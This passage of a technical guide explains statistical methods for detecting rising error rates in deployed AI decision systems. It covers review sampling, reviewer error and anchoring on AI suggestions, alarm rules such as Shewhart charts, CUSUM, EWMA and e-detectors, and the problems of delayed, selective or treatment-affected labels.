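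If the new errors are made with high confidence and targeting never picks them up, only the random reviews can find them. The table shows how much longer this takes in the running example as the random part shrinks.

| Random reviews a day | Chance of seeing one of the slice's errors on the first day | Time until a 95% chance of one sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 1 day |
| 100 | 45% | 5 days |
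| 50 | 26% | 10 days |
| 10 | 6% | 50 days |

Very small random samples also make the weighted estimate erratic. With ten random reviews a day, each stands for about 10,000 decisions, so one ordinary error adds ten percentage points to the day's estimated rate. The right split between random and targeted reviews depends on the data. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) mixes uniform and targeted sampling. It tuned the mix to minimize variance in an experiment on survey data, but fixed it at half and half in an experiment on proteins. When decisions involve large sums of money, a sensible compromise is to check all the biggest cases and a random sample of the rest. *Counting Under Disagreement* mentions this scheme but does not test it.

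Random reviews also give results that can be compared from month to month. Staff will change their targeting whenever a new concern comes up, and this will change the raw number of errors that targeted reviews find.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

The designs above fix the number of reviews in advance. In 1943, Harold Dodge, a colleague of Shewhart's at Bell Laboratories, published a plan that adjusts the amount of checking to what inspectors find. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the basic version, CSP-1. Inspectors check every item until *i* items in a row have passed, where *i* is a set number called the *clearing number*. They then check only a fraction *f* of the items until they find a defect, at which point they go back to checking every item.

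This works badly on the whole stream of decisions in the running example. Take a clearing number of 100 and a fraction of 1 in 200, which is the present rate of review. At a 1% error rate, staff would find an error after about 100 sampled reviews and return to full checking about five times on a normal day. The average number of full checks needed to get a run of *i* correct decisions is

(1 − *q*^*i*) ÷ (*p* × *q*^*i*), where *q* = 1 − *p*

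Here that comes to 173. Staff would review about 1,350 decisions on a normal day and about 2,400 after the update, so more than 97% of the wrong decisions would still go out unchecked. Requiring a longer run doesn't help, because a run of 500 would take about 15,000 full checks even when nothing is wrong.

The plan resumes full checking after any defect, but an AI system with a 1% baseline error rate makes errors all day. *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* includes a variant, CSP-2, that resumes full checking only after a set number of defects. Suppose staff resumed it when a second error came within 50 sampled decisions of the first. Full checking would then follow 39% of errors on normal days and 55% after the update, so the rule would still only weakly distinguish the two.

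The plan works very well within the failing slice. Suppose staff there use a clearing number of 50 and then check 1 decision in 20. This takes about 160 reviews on a normal day. After the update, staff would find an error after 67 decisions on average, which is less than an hour if cases arrive evenly around the clock. They would then check every decision until someone repaired the system, because a run of 50 correct decisions is practically impossible at a 30% error rate. That would take 2,000 reviews a day, four times what the staff now do. Running the plan in 50 such slices would take 8,000 reviews a day even with nothing wrong, so it suits a few slices where errors are rare or especially harmful.

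Full checking protects people only where the decision can wait for review, as with a large payment or a benefit refusal. Factories can hold goods back, and ASTM (2021), a standards organization, defines average outgoing quality on the assumption that inspectors replace the defective units they find. But an AI system's answer to a customer has usually gone out before anyone reviews it. When that happens, full checking only reduces the number of cases to correct later.

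### When reviewers are wrong

ASTM's continuous sampling standard also covers inspectors' mistakes. The supplier checks how effective a crew is by sampling units the crew has already inspected in full, which ASTM calls "checking inspection". Reviewers of AI decisions need a similar check, because all the calculations so far assume that the reviewers are always right.

Two numbers describe a reviewer's mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer marks as wrong, and *specificity* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer accepts. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives their correction:

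true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong decisions and accept 99% of correct ones. After the update they mark 2.25% of the sample as wrong, and the corrected rate is

(0.0225 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0125 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.58%

The correction fixes the average but does not recover the lost information. On a normal day these reviewers mark 1.79% of decisions as wrong, and more than half of those decisions are actually correct. When the true error rate rises from 1% to 1.58%, the operator sees a rise from 1.79% to 2.25%, and staff need nearly three times as many reviews for equally strong evidence of a change. When errors are rare, correct decisions marked as wrong therefore matter more than missed errors. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of posts break a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about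 half of the apparent violations false.

The formula is undefined if reviewers are as likely to reject a correct decision as a wrong one, because the denominator is then zero. It can also produce a negative rate when reviewers happen to mark few errors in a sample. More commonly, reviewers are less accurate on some cases than others. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of people checking alarms from industrial vibration sensors, puts the reviewers' false-positive rate at 5–10% where the signals are distinct. On the hardest cases, a blind test found a rate of 57.9%. The study corrects each group of cases separately, using a range of plausible rates instead of a single one.

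Reviewers' sensitivity also varies with the type of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that couldn't be recognized without understanding the rules for which figures count. If the slice's errors in the running example were of the second kind, the chance of catching at least one on the first day would fall from 95% to about 61%. A correction based on the reviewers' average sensitivity would hide how much harder these errors are to catch.

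An operator can't learn a reviewer's sensitivity, the share of AI errors they catch, from overall accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* models a reviewer who either catches an AI error or accepts the AI's answer. If 1% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. Operators can instead add cases with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. With 100 such cases, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The planted errors should include difficult ones, or the test will overestimate the reviewer's sensitivity.

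### Reviewers who see the answer first

Review usually means showing someone the system's answer and asking whether it is right. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how seeing the answer affects the reviewer's judgment. In their main experiment, crowdworkers labeled 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw only the quotes. Other groups also saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

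The control group's majority labels included only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81–87% in the groups that saw the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. The suggestions did not save time.

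The labels were subjective, and some people may have accepted a suggestion because it was good, so the study doesn't show that all the extra agreement was error. Tasks with a correct answer show the danger more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

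Reviewers are less likely to catch a wrong answer from the system if they have already seen it. For someone watching for a new failure, this is the worst kind of reviewer error, because all the reviewers of a failing slice see the same wrong answer. Asking several of them adds less than it seems to, since their agreement may only reflect the suggestion they share. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five people agreed on 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes without help and on 38% when the themes were already highlighted.

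The obvious remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own judgment before showing the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged the guilt of defendants in invented criminal cases. Wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before their judgment than when it came after. Invoice reviewers could likewise type the date from the scan before the program's reading appears. This takes longer than clicking "correct", but the work is the same whether the program was right or wrong. That matters because in Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer wrong ones.

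Blind review is harder when the output is a long written answer, because reviewers have to read the answer to judge it. Operators can still hide the system's confidence, the reason for choosing the case and any verdict from an automated judge. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), the human reviewer assessed over 200 records of AI agents working on industrial tasks without first seeing the language-model judge's assessment.

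## Deciding when the error rate has changed

Once reviewers report a daily error count, someone has to decide which counts warrant an investigation. In the running example, the average rises only from 5 errors a day to 7.9, so one day's count is rarely enough to tell whether the error rate has changed. An *alarm rule* is a procedure, fixed in advance, for deciding from a stream of reviews when to investigate. The rules below apply to the overall error rate and can be used only when the correct answer is available soon after each reviewed decision.

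### Why a fresh test every day fails

Running an ordinary significance test every evening would raise too many false alarms. If staff investigated whenever chance would produce a count that high less than 5% of the time, they would get a false alarm on one normal day in 20, or about 18 times a year. Real failures start twice a year in the running example, so about nine alarms in ten would be false, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

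Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, give a similar calculation. If an operator runs 81 independent tests at the 5% level while nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98.4%. In their simulation, a tester started with 20 observations and repeated the test on all the data so far after each new observation, until there were 100. Because these 81 tests shared most of their data, their results tended to agree, and the chance of a false alarm was lower, at about 23%, but still well above 5%.

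One remedy is to divide the 5% among all the days on which staff will ever test. Monitoring has no set end date, so the daily shares have to keep shrinking. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, consider a scheme in which the share for day *i* is proportional to 1/*i*². The shrinking shares prevent false alarms, but eventually they also make real ones very rare. In the running example, the limit for day 100 would be 19 errors, which the failing system reaches on about one day in 2,000.

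### False-alarm interval against detection delay

Statisticians who design alarm rules therefore weigh the average detection delay against the *false-alarm interval*, the average time between alarms while nothing is wrong, rather than looking at how often a single test goes wrong. A stricter rule lengthens both the delay and the interval. *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which is to fix the shortest acceptable false-alarm interval and then look for the rule with the shortest average delay.

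How tolerable a false-alarm rate looks depends on whether it is stated per observation or per day. Ackerman and colleagues note that one false alarm per 100 observations can look tolerable in a short experiment but be far too many in practice, and they suggest that an operator might need one per 5,000. At 500 reviews a day, the first rate produces five false alarms a day and the second produces one every ten days. An interval of 200 days between false alarms corresponds to 100,000 reviews.

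With two real failures and about 1.8 false alarms a year, an alarm is about as likely to be false as real. Staff who receive one should therefore run the clustering and replay tests before they switch anything off.

### The Shewhart chart

The oldest rule looks at one day at a time:

1. Work out the average daily count and its standard deviation while the system works normally. Here these are 5 and √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2.
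2. Set a limit, usually three standard deviations above the average. Here that is 11.7, so the alarm sounds at 12 errors.
3. Each day, compare the new count with the limit and ignore all earlier days.

If a normal day has probability α of reaching the limit, false alarms occur every 1/α days on average. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the textbook interval of about 370 observations for a chart with limits on both sides. With only the upper limit, it would be about 740. Both figures are for normally distributed measurements. Counts of rare errors aren't normally distributed, because they can't fall below zero but occasionally run far above the average. For the running example, the exact binomial calculation gives α = 0.52%, or a false alarm every 192 days. After the update, a day has a 10.3% chance of reaching 12 errors, so the average delay is 9.7 days.

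| Alarm at | False-alarm interval | Average delay after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 errors | 32 days | 3.7 days |
| 11 errors | 76 days | 5.8 days |
| 12 errors | 192 days | 9.7 days |
| 13 errors | 527 days | 17 days |

Actual times vary widely around these averages. With a limit of 12, there is a 14% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 normal days, and an 11% chance that the failure is still undetected after 20 days. The false-alarm interval also depends on the errors being independent, and the difficult Mondays described earlier would shorten it to about 50 days.

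### CUSUM

A run of days with 8, 9 and 10 errors would never set off this chart, although together they are good evidence of a change. Bourazas notes in *SPC slides 7* that a chart which uses only the current observation works well for large, abrupt shifts but discards useful recent history when a shift is small and lasting. To address this, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, in 1954, which keeps a running score of the evidence.

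The score rests on a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are an error rate of 1.58% and one of 1%. Each reviewed decision changes the score by the logarithm of that ratio:

wrong decision: ln(0.0158 ÷ 0.01) ≈ +0.457

correct decision: ln(0.9842 ÷ 0.99) ≈ −0.0059

The score *S* starts at zero. After each review, staff add the new value *z* and replace any negative result with zero:

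*S* = max(0, *S* + *z*)

An investigation begins when *S* passes a threshold *b*. One wrong decision raises the score by as much as about 78 correct ones lower it, so the score falls by about 0.6 on an average normal day and rises by about 0.7 on an average day after the update. Resetting negative scores to zero keeps months of good results from pushing the score far below zero, which would delay the detection of a new failure.

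Suppose the five days after the update bring the following (invented) counts and staff update the score once a day.

| Day | Errors in 500 reviews | Change in score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.16 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 11 | +2.16 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 9 | +1.23 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 8 | +0.77 | 4.77 |

With a threshold of 4.7, CUSUM raises an alarm on day 5. No day reached 12 errors, so the Shewhart chart would not have raised an alarm.

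If staff update the score after every review, a threshold of about 4.7 gives a false-alarm interval of 200 days. The average delay is then about 2,700 reviews, or 5.4 days, if the score is zero when the failure begins. The Shewhart chart takes 4.3 days longer with nearly the same false-alarm interval. The earlier detection spares about 2,500 people a wrong decision and requires no extra reviews.

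According to Wang and Xie, no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average detection delay than CUSUM, provided that the operator knows the exact error rates before and after the change. Prathapan, a research fellow at the US Food and Drug Administration, presented a program for monitoring medical AI that sets CUSUM's parameters, including the threshold, from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the detection delay for a given drop in performance.

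The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, is a close relative. Each day, staff mix the new count *x* into the old average *E*:

*E* = λ*x* + (1 − λ)*E*

JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains that CUSUM weights past data equally, while EWMA gives older data exponentially decreasing weights. With λ = 0.1, today's count has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9% and the count from a week ago about 5%. This averaging cuts the standard deviation from 2.2 errors to about 0.5, so a lasting rise of 2.9 errors eventually stands out. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), a package for the statistical language R, calculates the limits for a chosen interval between false alarms. It assumes normally distributed data, so an operator with five errors a day should check its limits by simulation.

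### How fast any rule can be

CUSUM's behavior reflects a general limit. For a false-alarm interval of at least γ, the average delay of any rule is at least about

ln(γ) ÷ *D*

where *D* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the old and new error distributions. *D* is the average evidence that one review supplies once the failure has begun, and in the running example it is

0.0158 × 0.457 − 0.9842 × 0.0059 ≈ 0.00144

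Wang and Xie's derivation explains the logarithm. While nothing is wrong, the chance that a run of CUSUM scores starting from zero reaches the threshold *b* before returning to zero is at most *e*^(−*b*). Raising the threshold by one therefore makes false alarms almost three times as rare. Once a failure begins, the score climbs by *D* per review on average, so the same increase adds only about 1/*D* reviews to the detection delay. Because the false-alarm interval grows exponentially with the threshold and the delay grows linearly, the delay grows with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval.

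The formula holds only as γ becomes very large, and it estimates the delay itself poorly. For γ = 100,000 reviews, it gives a delay of about 8,000 reviews, three times what CUSUM needs, because it leaves out constants that still matter at this scale. It is much better at predicting how much delay a stricter rule adds. Doubling CUSUM's false-alarm interval adds ln(2) ÷ *D*, or about 480 reviews (roughly one day). Moving the Shewhart limit from 12 to 13 errors multiplies the false-alarm interval by 2.7 and adds almost eight days to the delay. The same increase in CUSUM's interval would add about a day and a half.

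The divergence *D* shrinks much faster than the shift in the error rate. If the overall rate rose to 1.29% instead of 1.58%, the increase would be half as large, but *D* would fall to little more than a quarter of its value. Because healthy traffic dilutes the shift caused by a failing slice, applying the same rules to each slice separately can reveal the failure much sooner.

### Anytime-valid monitoring

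A CUSUM with a false-alarm interval of 200 days will eventually raise a false alarm, and the chance of one within a year is over 80%. Some operators want a stronger guarantee, for instance because each alarm means withdrawing a medical product. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a rule that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long it runs or how often staff look at the results. Statisticians call such a guarantee *anytime-valid*.

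The rule compares two confidence bounds:

1. Before release, staff review a sample of decisions and calculate an upper bound *U* on the approved error rate. The bound is too low with probability at most δ₁.
2. They choose a tolerance ε, the increase in the error rate that they are willing to ignore.
3. After release, they recalculate a lower bound *L* on the *running error rate* after each review or batch. This is the average of the true error rates from the start of monitoring up to that moment. The probability that *L* is ever too high, at any time, is at most δ₂.
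4. They raise an alarm when *L* > *U* + ε.

If the running error rate never exceeds the approved rate by more than ε, the probability that the rule ever raises an alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This guarantee requires independent observations and a loss with a fixed maximum, such as scoring each answer right or wrong. It holds however the error rate drifts after release, as long as staff use a lower bound built for changing rates. It covers only false alarms, not how quickly the rule detects a real increase. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) restates the rule and extends it to operators who have few known correct answers.

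Ordinary confidence bounds are unsuitable for step 3. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a standard lower bound meant to be wrong at most 10% of the time. It met that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as the data came in, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%. A bound designed for continuous checking stayed within the limit.

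The choice of bound also matters in step 1. Suppose staff in the running example reviewed 10,000 decisions before release, found 100 errors, and set δ₁ = 2.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general-purpose bound, adds √(ln(40) ÷ 20,000), or 1.36 percentage points, to the observed 1%, so *U* is 2.36%. The failure raises the overall rate to only 1.58%, so the rule could run for years without a justified alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that this bound is loose when losses vary little, as they do when 99% of decisions are correct, and recommend bounds that adapt to the variance. The exact binomial bound for the same sample is about 1.2%.

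The resulting rule is still slower than CUSUM. Suppose the failure begins on the first day of monitoring, *U* is 1.2%, the tolerance is zero and δ₂ is 2.5%. By a classic result of sequential testing, any rule with this guarantee needs at least ln(40) ÷ *D* reviews on average, where *D* is now the divergence between rates of 1.58% and 1.2%. That minimum is about 6,700 reviews, or 13 days. A tolerance of 0.2 percentage points would raise it to about 65 days. The guarantee covers all future false alarms, but it leaves the failure undetected for at least an extra week.

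In experiments, the rule distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, then fed it distorted images in batches of 50 and set the rule to raise an alarm if the error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points. Over 50 runs of each distortion, the only one that consistently harmed the network enough to raise alarms was moving the digits within the image, which people would probably find the mildest. These tests show that the method works when a large change is present from the first batch, but not how well it detects a small failure after months of good service.

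### When nobody knows the size of the shift

CUSUM's advantage depends on a guess about the new error rate. Staff tuned it to 1.58% because that is the rate in the example, but a real operator wouldn't know the rate in advance. The table shows how the two charts perform at other error rates when CUSUM stays tuned to 1.58%.

| True error rate | Shewhart chart, limit 12 | CUSUM tuned to 1.58% |
|---|---|---|
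| 1% (no failure) | Alarm every 192 days | Alarm every 200 days |
| 1.2% | 51 days | 28 days |
| 1.58% | 9.7 days | 5.4 days |
| 3% | 1.2 days | 1.2 days |

The simple chart works as well as the CUSUM for large jumps, and both are slow to detect small ones. This CUSUM's score rises on average only if the true error rate exceeds about 1.27%, so at 1.2% it drifts back toward zero and passes the threshold only if errors happen to cluster by chance. A moderately wrong guess about the size of the increase does little harm, however. A CUSUM tuned to a doubling of the error rate, with the same false-alarm interval, would still detect the rise to 1.58% in about 5.9 days.

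An operator can hedge by running several CUSUMs in parallel, each tuned to a different size of shift, but the thresholds must then be higher to keep the combined false-alarm interval the same. The *generalized likelihood ratio* avoids having to guess the size of the shift by searching all possible starting dates and sizes for the combination that best explains the data. Wang and Xie point out that the amount of computation generally grows with the length of the history. This is a serious problem for a sensor that reports thousands of times a second, but hardly matters for an operator with 500 reviews a day.

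Ackerman and colleagues use a *change-point model*, which doesn't need a known baseline. After each new observation, it splits the history at every possible date and compares the data before and after. It raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold, which rises over time to keep the risk of a false alarm constant. They applied it to a classifier's confidence scores, but it can also work on review results.

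*E-detectors* are a newer family of rules, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed for cases where nobody can specify the distributions exactly. A betting game explains the simplest one. Before each review, a gambler adds $1 to the pot and stakes the whole pot on the system having got worse. The review multiplies the pot by a factor *L*, which must average no more than 1 while the system works normally:

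*M* = *L* × (*M* + 1)

The likelihood ratio from the CUSUM example can serve as *L*. It multiplies the pot *M* by 1.58 after a wrong decision and by 0.994 after a correct one. The alarm sounds when *M* reaches a chosen value, say 100,000. While nothing is wrong, the bets are at best fair, so the average pot can't exceed the total that the gambler has put in. The pot must therefore take at least 100,000 reviews on average to reach $100,000, so false alarms are at least 200 days apart on average. This argument doesn't rely on large samples.

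The gambler can also divide the money among several bets, for example on error rates of 1.2%, 1.58% and 3%. The average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. With three equal bets, the successful one has to grow three times as large on its own, which adds roughly ln(3) ÷ *D*, or 760 reviews (a day and a half), to the delay in the running example. That extra delay is reasonable because the gambler no longer has to guess a single error rate.

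Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the basketball scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers. They defined normal performance as losing by at least one point on average, set a false-alarm interval of at least 1,000 games, and looked for a change to winning by more than one point on average. They assumed only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James rejoined the team. This is a single example, and the change was already known, but the data were as irregular as most error records, with averages and variances that changed from season to season.

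E-detectors still need some assumptions. In the running example, the chance of an error on each review, given all earlier results, must stay at or below 1% while the system is healthy. A difficult Monday with a 1.5% error rate breaks that condition, and so does a sample whose errors come in bunches.

### When a good history hides a new failure

The anytime-valid rule has a weakness that gets worse with time. It tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so every good day dilutes the bad ones that follow. After *T* normal days and *d* days of failure, the running error rate in the example is

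1% + 0.58% × *d* ÷ (*T* + *d*)

This passes 1.2% only when *d* is more than about half of *T*. If the update comes after 30 good days, the running rate stays below the threshold for another 16 days. If it comes after 200 good days, the rate stays below for another 105. The rule works as designed, because the average over the system's life is acceptable, but an operator wants to know how the system is performing now.

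Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. The test that starts on the day of the update has no earlier good results to dilute the failure. But because new tests keep starting forever, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer limited to δ. The method instead guarantees a false-alarm interval of at least 1/δ time steps. An operator who starts one test a day and wants 200 days between false alarms needs δ = 0.5%, which is much stricter than the usual 5%.

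No rule can fully meet both guarantees. Shin and colleagues show that a rule can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm and still watch for a change at any date, but its delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the failure. The delay grows far more slowly than the time itself, but a failure still takes longer to detect in a system that has worked well for years than in a new one. For a service that runs indefinitely, a false-alarm interval is usually more useful to guarantee, because an occasional false alarm does less harm than a monitor that gradually loses its sensitivity.

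A simpler method is a *sliding window*, in which staff calculate the error rate over only the most recent reviews. If the window is too short, noise hides small shifts, and if it is too long, older reviews again dilute a recent rise. Wang and Xie give a minimum length of ln(γ) ÷ *D* for one window-based method, with *D* calculated for the smallest shift that matters. That is about 8,000 reviews, or 16 days, for a rise to 1.58%, and about 30,000 reviews, or two months, for a rise to 1.29%. Like the delay formula it comes from, this minimum is only a rough guide at such sample sizes.

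### Slow decline and a moving baseline

Many operators recalculate the baseline from recent data, which prevents alarms based on outdated conditions but also lets a slow rise in errors pass unnoticed. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day and staff compare each day with the average of the previous 30. The current rate stays only about 0.16 percentage points above the baseline, or 0.8 extra errors in 500 reviews. After 100 days the error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, but the chart has looked almost normal throughout.

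This may be common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of the models examined got worse over time. The straightforward solution is to keep the baseline fixed at the approved rate and change it only by a recorded decision, after someone has checked why the error rate changed.

A fixed baseline has to be accurate, however. If the true rate at approval was 1.1% and staff recorded 1%, the CUSUM described above would raise a false alarm every 65 days instead of every 200. Reducing the baseline's standard error to 0.05 percentage points takes about 40,000 reviews, or 80 days' work at the present rate. A perfectly measured baseline would still lead to alarms about changes that don't matter, because with enough data even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant.

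For that reason, Heinrichs tests only for *relevant* deviations. The operator names a target, such as 95% accuracy, and a tolerance Δ, such as one percentage point. The method estimates current quality from recent observations and raises an alarm when

|estimated quality − target| > Δ + margin

The margin accounts for sampling error, repeated checks over the system's planned life, and possible dependence between neighboring observations. The rule responds to improvements as well as declines, because an unexplained improvement also deserves a look. Its limit on false alarms is only approximate, becoming more accurate as observations accumulate, so it is weaker than the guarantees of Podkopaev and Ramdas or Shin and colleagues. The theory also assumes that quality changes smoothly, whereas a faulty update changes it abruptly, but Heinrichs reports that the method still worked in tests with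 abrupt changes.

The tolerance needs as much care as the baseline. In the running example, where the system is normally wrong 1% of the time, the failure exceeds a tolerance of half a percentage point by only 0.08 points. Staff would need more than six months of reviews just to bring the standard error down to half of that difference. In the meantime, the system would get 30% of the cases in one slice wrong. An operator who sets a tolerance for the overall rate should therefore first work out how large a failure that tolerance would allow in the smallest slice that matters.

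## Monitoring when correct answers are late or missing

The alarm rules described so far need a correct answer soon after each reviewed decision. For many decisions, that answer comes months later or never.

### Label delay

Machine-learning researchers call a known correct answer a *label*. For a bank loan, the label is whether the borrower repays, which the bank may not know for a year or more. This *label delay* adds its full length to the detection delay. In the running example, CUSUM raises an alarm after an average of 5.4 days, when the update has caused about 3,100 wrong decisions. If each label arrived 90 days after its decision, the same rule would take about 95 days, and the update would cause about 55,000 wrong decisions before the alarm.

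The labels that arrive first are also unrepresentative. A borrower can default in the second month, but the bank can't count a loan as repaid until the last payment. Among loans that are two months old, nearly all the known outcomes are therefore defaults. To avoid this bias, the bank can compare loans at the same age, for example the shares of January and March loans in default after 60 days. This gives an earlier warning but misses failures that only cause defaults later.

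An insurer that wrongly denies a claim may never learn of the mistake, because if the patient doesn't appeal, the closed file looks just like that of a correct denial. The insurer can still get correct answers for a random sample of denied claims by having an expert read them. A refused loan is harder to check because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. An expert can check whether the refusal followed the bank's rules, but not whether the model's prediction was right.

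### Selective labels

Outcomes are called *selective labels* when the decisions themselves determine which outcomes can be observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court can learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases that defendant. The paper also cites findings that testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

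Missing outcomes can hide a failure. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a month and approves 6,000, and 5% of the approved borrowers default. An update then makes the model refuse a group of 500 applicants whom it used to approve, 5% of whom would have defaulted. The bank now records 275 defaults among 5,500 loans, which is still 5%. The repayment data do not include the 475 applicants who would have repaid, because the bank never lent to them.

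Retraining only on accepted cases can make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which every accepted case turns out well. A model fitted only to those cases moves to the most extreme setting allowed, because the data contain no bad outcomes that would favor a more moderate one.

Lenders have long used *reject inference* to estimate the missing outcomes of refused applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight the approved applicants or extrapolate from them. These estimates depend on the assumption that a refused applicant would have behaved like an approved one with the same recorded details. The assumption fails if a loan officer refused someone for a reason that isn't in the data.

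A more reliable method is to approve a small random share of the applicants whom the model would refuse. If the bank approves one in 50, the inverse-probability weights used for review samples give an unbiased estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid. This may be affordable for a lender like the hypothetical online platform in *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which receives thousands of applications a day, mostly for less than $1,000. Random approval is much harder to justify for bail decisions. Even for small loans, the results arrive only after the label delay.

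### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Outcomes can mislead even when they are available for everyone. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses a model that predicts which hospital patients will need an unplanned readmission within 30 days. A clinician who sees the prediction can schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. If the model correctly flags a patient and the appointment prevents the readmission, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

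Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would be readmitted without a follow-up appointment. All 100 get one, and the appointments prevent half of the readmissions, leaving 20. The model's *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, appears to be 20% instead of 40%. This figure would also change if clinicians trusted the model more or less, even if the model stayed the same. To judge the model itself, staff have to estimate what would have happened to each patient with and without an appointment.

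Feng and colleagues compare six monitoring designs. Each pairs one of three things to check with one of two data sources. The checks also use the *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who are not readmitted.

| What staff check | If the hospital randomizes follow-ups | If clinicians decide freely |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above a limit | Every patient must have some chance of each treatment | Same condition, a preliminary study of how clinicians choose, and no unrecorded factor that affects both treatment and outcome |
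| Predictive values stay above a limit in each named subgroup | Same condition, plus a limit for each subgroup | Same as above, plus a limit for each subgroup |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any subgroup | No such condition | No unrecorded factor that affects both treatment and outcome |

The first two checks weight each patient by the inverse of the chance of receiving the treatment they got. This fails if clinicians always follow the model, because some kinds of patient then never receive one of the treatments. A more accurate model makes this failure more likely. The check for extreme predictions compares the predicted risk with the observed outcome under the treatment the patient received, and needs no weights.

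Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change after 500 patients in 12 settings. The settings varied in the size of the change, the patients affected and the treatment under which their risk rose. The chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients was set at 10%. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was fastest when the change affected all patients, partly because deploying the model had already lowered the apparent positive predictive value. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the designs that corrected for treatment, the check for extreme predictions was consistently best at detecting the change.

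Randomizing follow-ups sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received a follow-up. It slowed detection of a change among patients without one, because clinicians who chose freely assigned more patients to that group. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for extreme predictions with ordinary clinical data is a reasonable choice here. A hospital that adopts this method should first make sure that the model's predicted risks are accurate in every subgroup, or the alarm may go off for a fault that was there from the beginning. All these results come from simulations, and each outcome still takes 30 days to observe under every design.

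### Proxy signals

An operator who can't wait for correct answers has to use a *proxy signal*, something measurable at once that stands in for correctness. Such monitoring is far from universal. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

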